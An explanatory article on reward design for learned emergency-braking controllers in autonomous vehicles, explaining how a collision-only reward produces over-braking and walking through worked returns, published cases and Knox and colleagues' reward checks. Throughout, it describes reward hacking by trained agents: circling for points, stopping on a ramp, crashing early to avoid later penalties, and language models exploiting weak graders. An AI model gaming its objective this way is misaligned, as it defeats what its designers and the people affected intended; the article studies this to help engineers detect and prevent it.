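# Reward design and specification gaming in learned safety controllers for autonomous vehicles

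## What a learned safety controller does and how it is trained

A learned safety controller is software that runs beside the software driving an autonomous vehicle and can overrule it. Most of the time it does nothing, but when it predicts danger, it substitutes its own action, usually braking, and then hands control back. Engineers train it by trial and error, mostly in simulation, instead of writing rules for when to brake. The training uses a number called the reward, which is higher for good outcomes and lower for bad ones.

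The choice of reward determines how readily the car brakes, and it is easy to get wrong. If the reward subtracts points only for crashes and near-crashes, braking carries no penalty, and training tends to produce a controller that brakes unnecessarily, too early, or too hard. This over-braking is an example of specification gaming, in which a machine learning system scores well on the written objective while defeating its purpose.

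### The driving system and the safety controller

Jha, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors*, set out the arrangement in a simple form. At each time step the *driving system*, the software that drives the car in normal operation, proposes an action. The *safety controller* takes in the same scene and picks from a short list of its own: emergency braking, a lane change to either side, acceleration, or *No-Op*, short for "no operation". Write d for the driving system's action, m for the safety controller's choice and a for what the car actually does. Then:

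a = d if m is No-Op; otherwise a = m.

An *intervention* is any time step on which the second case applies. The list includes No-Op because without it the controller would have to drive the car all the time, which it was not trained to do.

Because the two modules are separate, Jha and colleagues could train the controller without changing the driving system. Their driving system, an existing research agent, crashed in 565 of 1,000 simulated cut-ins, in which another car overtakes and then swerves in close ahead. With the controller running beside it, the system crashed in 128.

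Some newer designs adjust the driving system's plan instead of replacing it. In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026), the controller corrects the planned path only when the network's estimate that the original policy is safe falls below 0.3 and a second estimate, of whether the situation is still recoverable, is at least 0.1. The correction continues until the risk falls. In one hazard taken from real driving logs, the original policy was back in control at 9.9 seconds.

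Braking is the usual intervention, but it is not always safe. If a fast car is approaching from behind, braking makes that car close in faster, as Cui, Jha and colleagues (2024) point out in their paper on *iPrism*, a later controller that measures risk by the escape routes left open.

### Fixed rules and time to collision

Most new cars already have automatic emergency braking. The US federal rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* (eCFR), defines this as a system that detects an imminent collision in or near the vehicle's path and controls the brakes to avoid the collision or make it less severe. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that twenty manufacturers have met a voluntary pledge to fit it on nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United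 States.

Conventional emergency braking follows a fixed rule. The comparison system in *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) is typical. It brakes when the time to collision with the vehicle ahead drops below 1.4 seconds, so an engineer can predict from the rule when the car will brake. A learned controller can respond to a developing cut-in before any fixed limit is reached, and it can use information that a one-line rule ignores. But its braking point can't be read directly from the trained network, so an engineer has to judge the controller by the reward used to train it and by how it behaves.

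*Time to collision* (TTC) is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. It gives the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed or lane. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) is 40 metres behind another travelling at 10 metres per second, the closing speed is 10 metres per second and the TTC is 40 / 10 = 4 seconds. When the gap is steady or growing, the formula gives no impact time. Standard No. 127 uses TTC to set the starting gap in its tests. For example, a car approaching at 80 km/h behind a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h begins the test at a TTC of 5 seconds, which is a gap of about 83 metres.

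A *threshold breach* is a time step at which a risk measure crosses a fixed limit. With a TTC limit of 2 seconds, the car above is in breach once the gap falls below 20 metres. There is no agreed limit. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025), which trains a speed controller, uses 4 seconds and cites earlier work putting the range at 1.5 to 5 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, that range corresponds to gaps of 15 to 50 metres.

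### Reinforcement learning, one drive at a time

The training method is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In the example of the same two cars, suppose the driving system has failed to detect the slower car and keeps its speed.

The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the gap and the two speeds. Real controllers have to work from sensors. The one that Jha and colleagues built receives images from three front-facing cameras, stacked with those from the four previous time steps. The *action* is what the controller chooses, here No-Op or braking at 5 metres per second squared. The controller's *policy* is the rule that maps what it observes to an action. The *reward* is the number it receives at each time step. For illustration, the reward here is −100 for a collision,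 −1 for a TTC under 2 seconds and −1 for each intervention, and a time step lasts one second.

| Time | Gap, closing speed, TTC if the controller brakes at 2 s | Action | Reward | Gap, TTC if it stays at No-Op | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m, 10 m/s, 4 s | No-Op | 0 | 40 m, 4 s | 0 |
| 1 s | 30 m, 10 m/s, 3 s | No-Op | 0 | 30 m, 3 s | 0 |
| 2 s | 20 m, 10 m/s, 2 s | Brake | −1 | 20 m, 2 s | 0 |
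| 3 s | 12.5 m, 5 m/s, 2.5 s | Brake | −1 | 10 m, 1 s | −1 |
| 4 s | 10 m, 0 m/s, none | No-Op | 0 | Contact | −100 |

An *episode* is one drive from start to finish, and *termination* is whatever ends it, often a collision. In the speed controller just mentioned, a crash subtracts 50 points and ends the episode, so nothing that would have happened afterwards affects the score.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and it is what training maximises. Here it is −2 with braking and −101 without. In practice training usually counts later rewards for less, by means of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

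return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the two returns become about −1.5 and −66.3. The crash penalty comes last, so a lower γ shrinks it further, and setting γ too low can produce a controller that reacts late.

How does the controller get from these numbers to a braking point? The one in Jha and colleagues uses a form of Q-learning. For each available action its network outputs an estimate of the return still to come, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. At first the estimates are worthless and many of the actions are random. After every step, training moves the estimate for the action just taken towards

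reward + γ × (best estimate in the next state).

In the example, the first crash pulls the estimate for No-Op at ten metres towards −1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −91. Braking from ten metres is little better, since shedding 10 metres per second at that strength takes exactly the ten metres that remain. Because both options at ten metres are so poor, the estimate for No-Op at twenty metres also falls, to below −75, while the estimate for braking there settles at −1.9. The controller therefore learns to brake at twenty metres from the penalties in the reward and the physics of the simulator, without anyone having written a rule about that distance.

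Training is done in simulation because a partly trained policy crashes often. Jha and colleagues trained their policy for 100 episodes on a single cut-in with mid-range distance and speed, then tested it on all 1,000 variants. Once the car is on the road, the network uses only its sensor inputs, not the reward. Any mistake in the reward then remains only in the policy's learned behavior, where it is much harder to spot.

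The table leaves out comfort. Passengers feel how abruptly the brakes come on as well as how hard. The common measure of abruptness is *jerk*, the rate of change of acceleration. Going from no braking to 5 metres per second squared in half a second gives a jerk of 5 / 0.5 = 10 metres per second cubed, while making the same change over two seconds gives 2.5. *How to Brake?* (2025), which trains an emergency-braking policy, includes jerk in the reward, along with terms for collisions and TTC-based risk and a bonus for finishing an episode without a crash.

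### Specification gaming

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It is also called reward hacking.

The classic example is a boat-racing agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They trained it on the video game CoastRunners. Human players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect racing well. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing each lap to hit them as they came back. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, even though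 it repeatedly caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way.

The agent had correctly maximised a faulty reward. More training would not have helped, because a better optimiser collects more points in the lagoon. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in AI systems. They describe agents in the dungeon game NetHack that maximised the feedback they received by staying on the early levels and killing monsters for points.

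Dharna and colleagues also use the boat to show that the reward is only half of the specification, and the environment is the other half. The agent would probably not have gone in circles if the targets had been laid out a little differently or there had been no lagoon. For a safety controller, the environment includes the traffic in the simulator. If every training drive contains a dangerous cut-in, the controller gets little practice at not intervening in uneventful drives, however the reward treats unnecessary interventions.

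*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Skalse and colleagues with a formal definition of a hackable reward. A reward is hackable if optimising it can lower the true reward, the score that captures what the designer wanted. By that definition most practical rewards are hackable to some degree, so a designer should expect the problem and look for it.

### Missed dangers and false activations

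A safety controller can fail to intervene when a crash is coming (a *missed danger*) or intervene when there is no real danger (a *false activation*). Standard No. 127 tests for both. The car must brake in time to avoid touching a pedestrian dummy or a vehicle ahead that is stopped, slower or braking. It must also drive at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and between two parked cars 4.5 metres apart. In these two tests, the system must not add 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 metres per second squared) to any braking by the driver.

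Neither error has been solved, even in conventional systems. In November 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the main compliance date for its automatic emergency braking mandate from 2029 to 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, cites preliminary tests in which current systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency also asks for data on false-positive braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

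Those risks make a false activation more than a nuisance. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), a study of learned emergency braking, classes the false-brake rate as a safety measure, along with impact speed and near misses, and jerk as a comfort measure. Jha and colleagues penalized activation in their reward because dangerous situations are rare and the controller should not disturb normal driving. However, their drop from 565 crashes to 128 measures only missed dangers, so a controller that also braked on empty roads could have produced the same figure.

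Training can weigh needless interventions against missed ones only if the reward penalizes both. Suppose the slower car in the table is replaced with a steel plate that poses no danger. Two steps of braking now earn −2 and No-Op earns 0, so training favours No-Op wherever the controller can tell a plate from a car. Without the penalty for intervening, both choices would earn 0 and training would not favour the smoother drive. It is just as easy to set the penalty too high. At 100 per step, braking for the real car loses 200 points while hitting it loses 101, so the best policy is to crash.

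## Why a reward for avoiding collisions alone produces over-braking

Without the penalty for intervening, the reward from the two-car example subtracts only 100 for a collision and 1 for every time step with a TTC under 2 seconds. If a time step now lasts 0.1 seconds, a TTC that stays under 2 seconds for half a second subtracts 5 points. The reward seems complete because it penalizes the events that a safety controller exists to prevent.

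### One thousand approaches to a slower car

Suppose the driving system, left to itself, approaches a slower car 1,000 times. In 989 approaches it slows down in good time. In ten it brakes late, and the TTC stays under 2 seconds for five steps before it recovers. In one it crashes. With the controller at No-Op throughout, the returns add up to

(1 × −100) + (10 × 5 × −1) + (989 × 0) = −150,

or −0.15 per approach. (A car closing at constant speed also spends about 20 steps under 2 seconds before contact. Counting those would make the average −0.17 and change nothing below.)

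A controller that brakes early in every approach, well before the TTC gets near 2 seconds, has no collisions or breaches, so it earns 0 each time. This is the highest possible return because every term in the reward is a penalty. Braking in all 1,000 approaches is therefore an optimal policy, and the 989 unnecessary interventions do not change the score.

A controller that could pick out the eleven dangerous approaches in advance would also earn 0, by braking in those and leaving the others alone. With perfect foresight, then, the good controller and the over-braking one tie. Uncertainty breaks the tie. Let p be the chance that an approach ends in a crash if the controller does nothing, C the collision penalty and b the expected number of breached steps. No-Op is worth −(pC + b) and early braking is worth 0, so braking wins whenever

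pC + b > 0.

When the reward only penalizes collisions, any estimated risk of a crash makes braking score higher than continuing. A network trained on one crash among many similar-looking approaches assigns a little of the crash penalty to all of them, so it favors braking in every one.

Changing C does not prevent over-braking. The average for No-Op is −1.05 with C = 1,000 and −0.051 with C = 1, both below 0. The discount factor makes no difference either, because discounting zero leaves it at zero. A penalty for each intervention would make the right-hand side of the condition positive.

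The same reasoning applies to when the car brakes and how hard. In the earlier example, the controller can start braking at a gap of 20 metres and still keep the TTC at or above 2 seconds. Starting at 30, 40 or 150 metres earns the same reward of 0. But if the measured gap is off by a metre or two, or the car ahead also slows, starting at 20 metres sometimes causes a breach that starting at 40 would avoid, so training favours the earlier start. Full emergency braking incurs no more penalty than light braking, and it leaves a larger margin.

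*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports this outcome for a policy that drove the whole car on a simulated highway. A collision penalty taught the car to avoid collisions but left it "too conservative", so the designers added a reward for speed. They then added a third term, for keeping to the right-hand lane, because the car kept switching between two safe lanes.

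### Other ways to exploit the reward

The maximum reward is 0, which a controller gets by preventing both collisions and breaches, and the simplest way to do that is to brake to a halt and hold the brakes for the rest of the drive. Designers of whole driving policies guard against this. *MILER* (2026) raises its penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and rough driving gradually over the first 2% of training, so that the agent does not settle on "remaining stationary", which may appear to be the safest policy. *Optimal Reward Shaping* (2026), a study of automated parking, applies a small penalty at every time step to discourage idling. This works only if the drive ends on arrival, because over a drive of fixed duration a moving car and a stationary one accumulate the same penalty.

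A bonus for each collision-free time step makes standing still more attractive. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists a small bonus of this kind among the reward terms in use. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 per step, with ten steps per second, and the drive is 300 metres long. A car travelling at 15 metres per second finishes in 20 seconds and earns 20 points, while a car that stops at once and stays there until a 60-second time limit earns 60.

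A controller can also score higher by crashing early. In heavy traffic where other cars keep cutting in, the rest of the drive might bring 150 breached steps, for a penalty of 150 points. Crashing now loses only 100 points and ends the episode, so the controller avoids the later penalties. Stopping somewhere safe would lose no points, so the exploit matters mainly where the controller cannot stop, for example because the designer has capped how long it may brake. It also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 per step, even an endless run of breaches adds up to no more than 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100 points, and these 150 add up to about 78, so crashing no longer scores higher. With γ = 0.999, they add up to about 139, which makes crashing the better-scoring choice again.

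Ending an episode early lowers an agent's total reward if the rest of the drive would have earned a net reward, and raises it if the rest would have earned a net penalty. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), agents earn 0.25 for each waypoint they reach. A crash ends the drive for agents with a high collision penalty, so they lose the remaining waypoint rewards on top of the penalty. If the reward consists only of penalties, agents have no future rewards to lose by crashing. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) instead halts a crashed car where it is and keeps the episode running.

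Behavior similar to the early crash has occurred in practice. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes trials with whole driving policies in which a collision carried a larger penalty than violations such as leaving the road. The car drove off the road and took the smaller penalty instead of learning to avoid the collision. The problem was worst when avoiding the collision required a series of correct actions, which is harder to learn than a single swerve.

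The remaining exploit comes from leaving following traffic out of the simulator. Suppose the controlled car and a car 20 metres behind it are both travelling at 20 metres per second when the controlled car brakes hard. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes equally hard. The following car therefore needs 30 metres more than the controlled car to stop, but the gap is only 20 metres, so it hits the controlled car. If the simulator contains no following car, the same braking earns 0. Even with one, TTC as defined here would miss the danger because it covers only the vehicle ahead. Adding traffic from recorded drives only partly fixes this. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, some cars can follow their recorded paths without reacting. A following car of that kind would hit a braking car even where a human driver would have slowed in time, so the simulation would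 overstate the danger of braking.

### Observed cases of excessive caution

The best-documented cases concern whole driving policies or simulated traffic rather than safety controllers, so they apply here only to the extent that the rewards have the same structure.

Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) provide the main historical example in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*. They trained a policy to control a car's acceleration through an unprotected left turn and a highway merge, among simulated drivers who might yield, ignore the car or speed up. In the left turn, a collision scored −50, failing to finish scored 0, and finishing after n steps of 0.1 seconds scored 50e^(−n/50) + 10. To get safer driving, they first tried raising the collision penalty, for example to 1,000. The resulting policies were overly conservative and often did not attempt the manoeuvre.

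A larger crash penalty makes waiting the better choice at much lower levels of crash risk. Finishing in ten seconds earns about 17 points. If an attempt ends in a crash with probability p and otherwise succeeds, it beats waiting when 17(1 − p) > Cp, where C is the crash penalty. This holds up to a crash risk of about 25% when C = 50, but only up to about 1.7% when C = 1,000.

Tang and colleagues then kept the penalty at 50 and changed what training maximises. Instead of the average return, they used the average of the worst fraction α of returns, a measure called conditional value at risk. A small α gives a cautious policy, and α = 1 gives the ordinary average. They tested the merge 100 times at each setting, in traffic like that of training and in faster traffic:

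| α | Training traffic: collisions, completed merges | Top speed of traffic raised by 5 m/s: collisions, completed merges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0%, 100% | 0%, 4% |
| 0.3 | 0%, 100% | 0%, 54% |
| 0.6 | 0%, 100% | 2%, 90% |
| 1.0 | 8%, 92% | 10%, 88% |

In the faster traffic, the most cautious policy never crashed but completed only 4 of 100 merges. It would still tie for first in a ranking based on collisions alone.

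In *InfoGAIL*, Li, Song and Ermon (2017) trained a car in the racing simulator TORCS to imitate human drivers from camera images, with some extra reward terms. In one failure, which they attributed to an excessive reward for avoiding collisions, the car turned repeatedly behind the vehicle in front, using the added friction to slow down dramatically. A penalty on deceleration would have applied to this behavior, but a penalty for pressing the brake pedal would not, because the car slowed down by steering.

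*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports stalling in simulated road users built for testing self-driving cars. Settings steer each road user towards a higher score for safety, map compliance, speed or acceleration. Every score is a sum of penalties, and the speed score penalises speed itself, so a car that hardly moves scores well. When steering in an early version of the model raised the speed score by 51.3, 75.9% of its agents moved less than 0.1 metres per time step, and their average speed was 61% of that in the recorded traffic.

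The final version gained only 8.15 on the same score but kept 94.7% of the recorded speed. Its stalled share was 65.1%, only 2.1 percentage points more than without steering. The early version drove worse but scored six times as high, and Lu and colleagues conclude that such scores need to be read together with physical checks on stalling and speed. The early version was also trained for only 40,000 steps, against 200,000 for the final one. However, the model learns to reproduce recorded driving rather than to maximise the score directly, so this comparison provides little evidence about the effect of longer training under reinforcement learning.

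### Stronger optimisers and Goodhart's law

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents exploit a faulty reward more. In one simulation, a learned policy controls the acceleration of a car joining a highway among human-like drivers. The true aim is to minimize average journey time, but the training reward (the *proxy*) uses average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway kept moving at full speed, but left the passengers on the ramp stuck there.

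Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards across traffic, epidemic control, insulin dosing and a video game. Five led to a drop in the true reward, and in four of those the drop came suddenly at a certain network size. Three of the four traffic rewards were in that group. Giving the controller finer control over acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy stayed about the same. The sudden drops are the most troubling finding for a safety controller, because sensible braking by a small pilot network is weak evidence that a larger one trained on the same reward will brake sensibly too.

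Later work confirms how bad the merge exploit is. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, trained a policy on the speed proxy in the same environment and measured a true reward of about −57,400, compared with −2,280 for a standard model of human driving and −930 for a policy trained on the true reward. Penalising the policy for straying from the situations and actions typical of the human model raised its true reward to −1,150. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained against the worst true reward still consistent with the proxy and obtained better worst-case results than the earlier method over five environments.

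Recent evidence on the effect of model size comes from outside driving and is mixed. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger vision-language models exploited the reward less, but the largest, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9% under the better of two rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models of three sizes on medical questions with a weak automatic grader. The larger models gave better answers, but the share of newly credited points that a stronger panel rejected grew at a comparable rate. Neither result is a reason to expect a larger network to make up for a missing term in the reward.

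The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for this pattern in small artificial environments such as grids and trees. They paired true rewards with imperfect proxies. As they optimised the proxies harder, the true reward first rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

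Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall in true reward geometrically. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. Its return is then the sum of those frequencies weighted by reward, and the achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces and corners. Training moves the policy towards the corner that is best for the proxy. If the proxy and true rewards point less than 90 degrees apart, the first stretch of that path almost always improves the true reward as well. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to bend, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The researchers use this to derive a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the fall.

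The example of 1,000 approaches can illustrate the same curve. Suppose the controller imperfectly ranks the approaches by apparent risk, so that the 50 it ranks riskiest account for 140 of the 150 penalty points. Suppose also that each approach with braking causes half a point of real harm to passengers and following drivers, which the written reward omits.

| Approaches in which the controller brakes | Written return | True return |
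|---|---|---|
| None | −150 | −150 |
| The riskiest 50 | −10 | −35 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | −500 |

Braking in the riskiest 50 cases instead of none raises both the written return and the true return. Beyond that, training adds the last 10 points of written return but lowers true return by 465 points.

### Faulty reward, too little training or justified caution

Over-braking can have causes other than a flawed reward. Training may have stopped before it reached a better policy, or the sensors may be so poor that braking is the right choice. A passenger could not tell these causes apart, but each needs a different fix.

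The main test is to run the trained controller and a calmer reference policy, such as a fixed TTC rule, on the same drives and compare their returns, first under the written reward and then under the best available estimate of the true one. The second comparison can use Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, in which a policy optimised for a reasonable proxy earns less true reward than a base policy. The reference policy must use the same sensor data as the controller, or it may score higher only because it has better information.

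| Likely cause | Written return | True return | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reward | Controller at least matches the reference | Controller does worse | Change the reward |
| Too little training | Controller does worse | Usually worse too | Train longer or differently |
| Justified caution | Controller at least matches the reference | Controller does better | Improve the sensors, or accept the braking |

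Over the 1,000 approaches, a controller that brakes every time scores 0 on the written reward, while one that brakes only in the riskiest 50 scores −10. On the true reward, the first scores −500 and the second −35. The written reward favours the worse controller, so the reward is at fault and more training would only entrench the over-braking. If the designer had trained on the true reward and the controller still braked every time, that would suggest a problem with the training, because the controller would be scoring −500 when −35 was possible.

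In fog, the sensors may not show which approaches will end in a crash. If one in 100 does, No-Op loses at least 1,000 points over 1,000 approaches and constant braking loses 500, so the caution is justified. To confirm that the sensors are the reason for the extra braking, an engineer can retrain the controller with exact positions from the simulator and see whether the extra braking disappears.

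*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) explains why undertrained policies tend to be too cautious. Early in training, an agent hits things far more often than it reaches its goal. Its estimates of future return become too pessimistic, and training makes actions such as harder acceleration less likely before the agent has learned to use them well. The paper's remedy is to ensure that the agent also gets enough positive rewards early on, and the gradual penalties in *MILER* address the same problem. Restarting training from the calmer reference policy is a further way to check whether the reward is faulty. If it is, the policy should drift back to over-braking, but if the first run had merely got stuck, the restarted policy should keep its higher return.

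The refusals to turn in Tang and colleagues may result from a failure of training rather than a bad reward. One standard algorithm in their comparison completed 100 of 100 left turns in training traffic without a crash. Even under the larger penalty of 1,000, a policy that never crashed would earn about 17 points per turn, against 0 for waiting. If the algorithm's real crash rate is below 1.7%, turning is better than waiting under that penalty, and training failed to find the better policy. The 100 clean runs cannot settle this, since they are compatible with a crash rate of up to about 3%.

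Their merge results show how much the choice of the better policy can depend on the collision penalty C. Suppose a completed merge is worth 15 points, the reward for finishing in ten seconds. In the faster traffic, the policy with α = 0.6 then averages 0.90 × 15 − 0.02 × 50 = 12.5 points per attempt, and the one with α = 0.02 averages 0.04 × 15 = 0.6. By that measure, the second policy's extreme caution is a mistake. With a penalty of 1,000, the α = 0.6 policy's average falls to −6.5 and the cautious policy has the higher return. Comparing returns can show which policy a given penalty favours, but the designer still has to decide how large the penalty should be.

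Rare crashes also make these comparisons noisy. In the 1,000 approaches, a single crash accounts for 100 of the 150 points. The standard error of the average return is about 0.1 per approach, about two-thirds of the 0.15 gap between No-Op and braking. With 100,000 approaches, the standard error drops to about 0.01.

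## Checking a reward on paper before training

It can take 100,000 simulated approaches to compare trained controllers reliably. Designers can find the worst faults in a reward much sooner, because the formula gives a return for any drive they can describe. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks of this kind and applied them to published driving policies.

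Their sample was 19 papers. They included every paper on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving that they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, which gave 13, and added six from respected venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They then picked ten "focus papers", arbitrarily by their own account, and worked out each one's reward in full, usually with help from its authors. Ten papers are too few to give precise rates for the field, but these are well regarded and were not chosen for their flaws. They all concern policies that drive the whole car, so the checks need some changes before they fit a safety controller.

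### Write out the full problem

The first step is to write down the reward, the discount factor, the events that end a drive and the length of a time step, because each can change which behaviour scores best. In the early-crash exploit, the discount factor and the rule for ending a drive had this effect. Only one of the ten focus papers gave all four items.

The next step is to separate the terms that measure outcomes from those that guide how the car drives. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and they found guidance terms in at least 13 of the 19 papers. One paper penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room. Some forms of guidance, such as potential-based shaping, provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight focus papers with guidance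 terms discussed such a guarantee. The running example's penalty for a TTC under 2 seconds is also partly guidance, since a short TTC does harm only if it leads to a crash or frightens someone.

### Compare a crash with a parked car

The preference test calculates the return of two drives that almost everyone would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. If the drive that crashes has the higher return, the reward is wrong.

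They could score only nine of the ten rewards, because collisions were impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. The table shows three of those seven, followed by the two that passed.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues, CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Chen and colleagues, urban driving | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
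| Wang and colleagues, two-level driving policy | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Isele and colleagues, crossing intersections | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Cai and colleagues, driving among pedestrians | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

(For the crash in the last row, the paper's appendix prints −515.71. Its own formula gives about −2,342, which also matches its later results.)

When a reward scores crashing above parking, the usual cause is that progress earns points at every step while a collision is penalised once. A penalty that looks large beside one step's reward can then be tiny beside the total. The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre of progress, so a car that crashes after 500 metres has earned 500 points, and wrecking it completely subtracts 0.00002. The crash penalty would have to exceed 500 points before parking scored higher.

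These returns depend on assumptions, such as no discounting and a 1 km route where a paper gives no length. Margins of hundreds of points leave plenty of room for error in those assumptions. One of the seven failures comes from a racing video game, where road-safety standards don't apply, as Knox and colleagues accept.

A designer should also compare the scores of other pairs of drives. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a blocked car that may score better by hitting the obstacle than by waiting. The reward by Chen and colleagues subtracts 0.1 for every tenth of a second and 10 for a collision, so waiting ten seconds behind a stalled van loses as many points as driving into it.

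### Work out the crash rate that the reward accepts

A reward can rank success above parking and parking above a crash, yet still favor a reckless policy. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of a reward of 10 for success, 0 for parking and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one drive in ten and succeeds on the rest averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked.

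The indifference test finds the crash rate at which driving and parking tie. Write G for the return of a drive and p for the share of drives that succeed. The two options tie when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

Suppose a successful trip is worth 10, parking 0 and a crash −90, and each trip is 10 km long. Driving and parking score the same when 10p − 90(1 − p) = 0, where p is the probability that a trip succeeds. This gives p = 0.9, or nine successful trips for each crash. If a crashed trip covers half its length, the distance per crash is (9 + 0.5) × 10 = 95 km. Any policy that crashes less often than once per 95 km therefore scores better than staying parked.

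A designer who would accept only one crash per million kilometres can do the same calculation in reverse to find the crash penalty. A million kilometres is 100,000 trips, so the designer needs 99,999.5 successes per crash and must score a crash at −999,995, or about minus one million. The calculation is simpler when parking scores 0, because the number of successes per crash then equals the crash penalty divided by the reward for success.

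Knox warns that clipping in the training code can remove almost all of a penalty this large. Clipping replaces any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. If the range is −1 to 1, a success worth 10 becomes 1 and a crash worth minus one million becomes −1. The accepted crash rate then rises from one per million kilometres to one per 15 kilometres.

Knox and colleagues applied the test to the two rewards that had ranked the crash below parking. Driving and parking scored equally at one crash per 1.02 km under Cai and colleagues' reward and one per 0.11 km under Isele and colleagues'. For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37. Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as this driver and still score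 better than a parked car, which implies that the driver crashes roughly once per 2,000 km. Comparing police-reported crashes with bumps in a short simulated task is crude, but that is unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

The result also depends on the time limit. Isele and colleagues subtract 0.01 points for every 0.2 seconds, so a car that waits out a 20-second limit loses 1 point. They also used a 60-second limit, which raises that loss to 3 points. If a successful crossing still takes four seconds, the longer limit reduces the accepted distance per crash from about 110 metres to under 50, although the reward formula is the same.

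### Look for missing and double-counted outcomes

An outcome with no term in the reward has no influence on training unless it happens to affect another term. To find missing outcomes, a designer can list everyone the drive affects and what each of them cares about, then check whether the reward has a term for each concern. The list by Knox and colleagues includes progress, travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. For a safety controller, the list should also include needless braking and the danger to following traffic. The journal version, *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023), classifies a missing outcome as a definite flaw, whereas the earlier version called it a warning sign.

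A reward can also include a term that measures the wrong thing. If the reward for progress is the fraction of the route completed, a car that always stops halfway gets the same average as one that finishes half its trips and declines the others, although most passengers would much prefer the second. A jerk penalty can similarly be a poor measure of comfort. Knox and colleagues point out that a driver who brakes later than a passenger would like can frighten the passenger even when the stop is safe, and if the braking is smooth, the jerk penalty won't reflect that.

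Double counting is the opposite fault. Their example is a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs, both of which include damage to the car. In the running example, the 20 or so breached steps before contact raise the total penalty for a crash from 100 points to about 120. That may be acceptable, but the designer should use the full figure in the indifference test.

### Adapt the tests to a safety controller

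The reward that penalises only collisions and breaches easily passes the crash-or-park test, with −120 for the crash and 0 for the parked car. It does even better on the indifference test. A successful drive also scores 0, so p = 1 and no risk of a crash is acceptable under this reward. By that measure it is safer than all nine published rewards, yet it is the one that produces over-braking. Only a direct comparison of the parked car and the successful drive reveals the fault, which is that both score the same.

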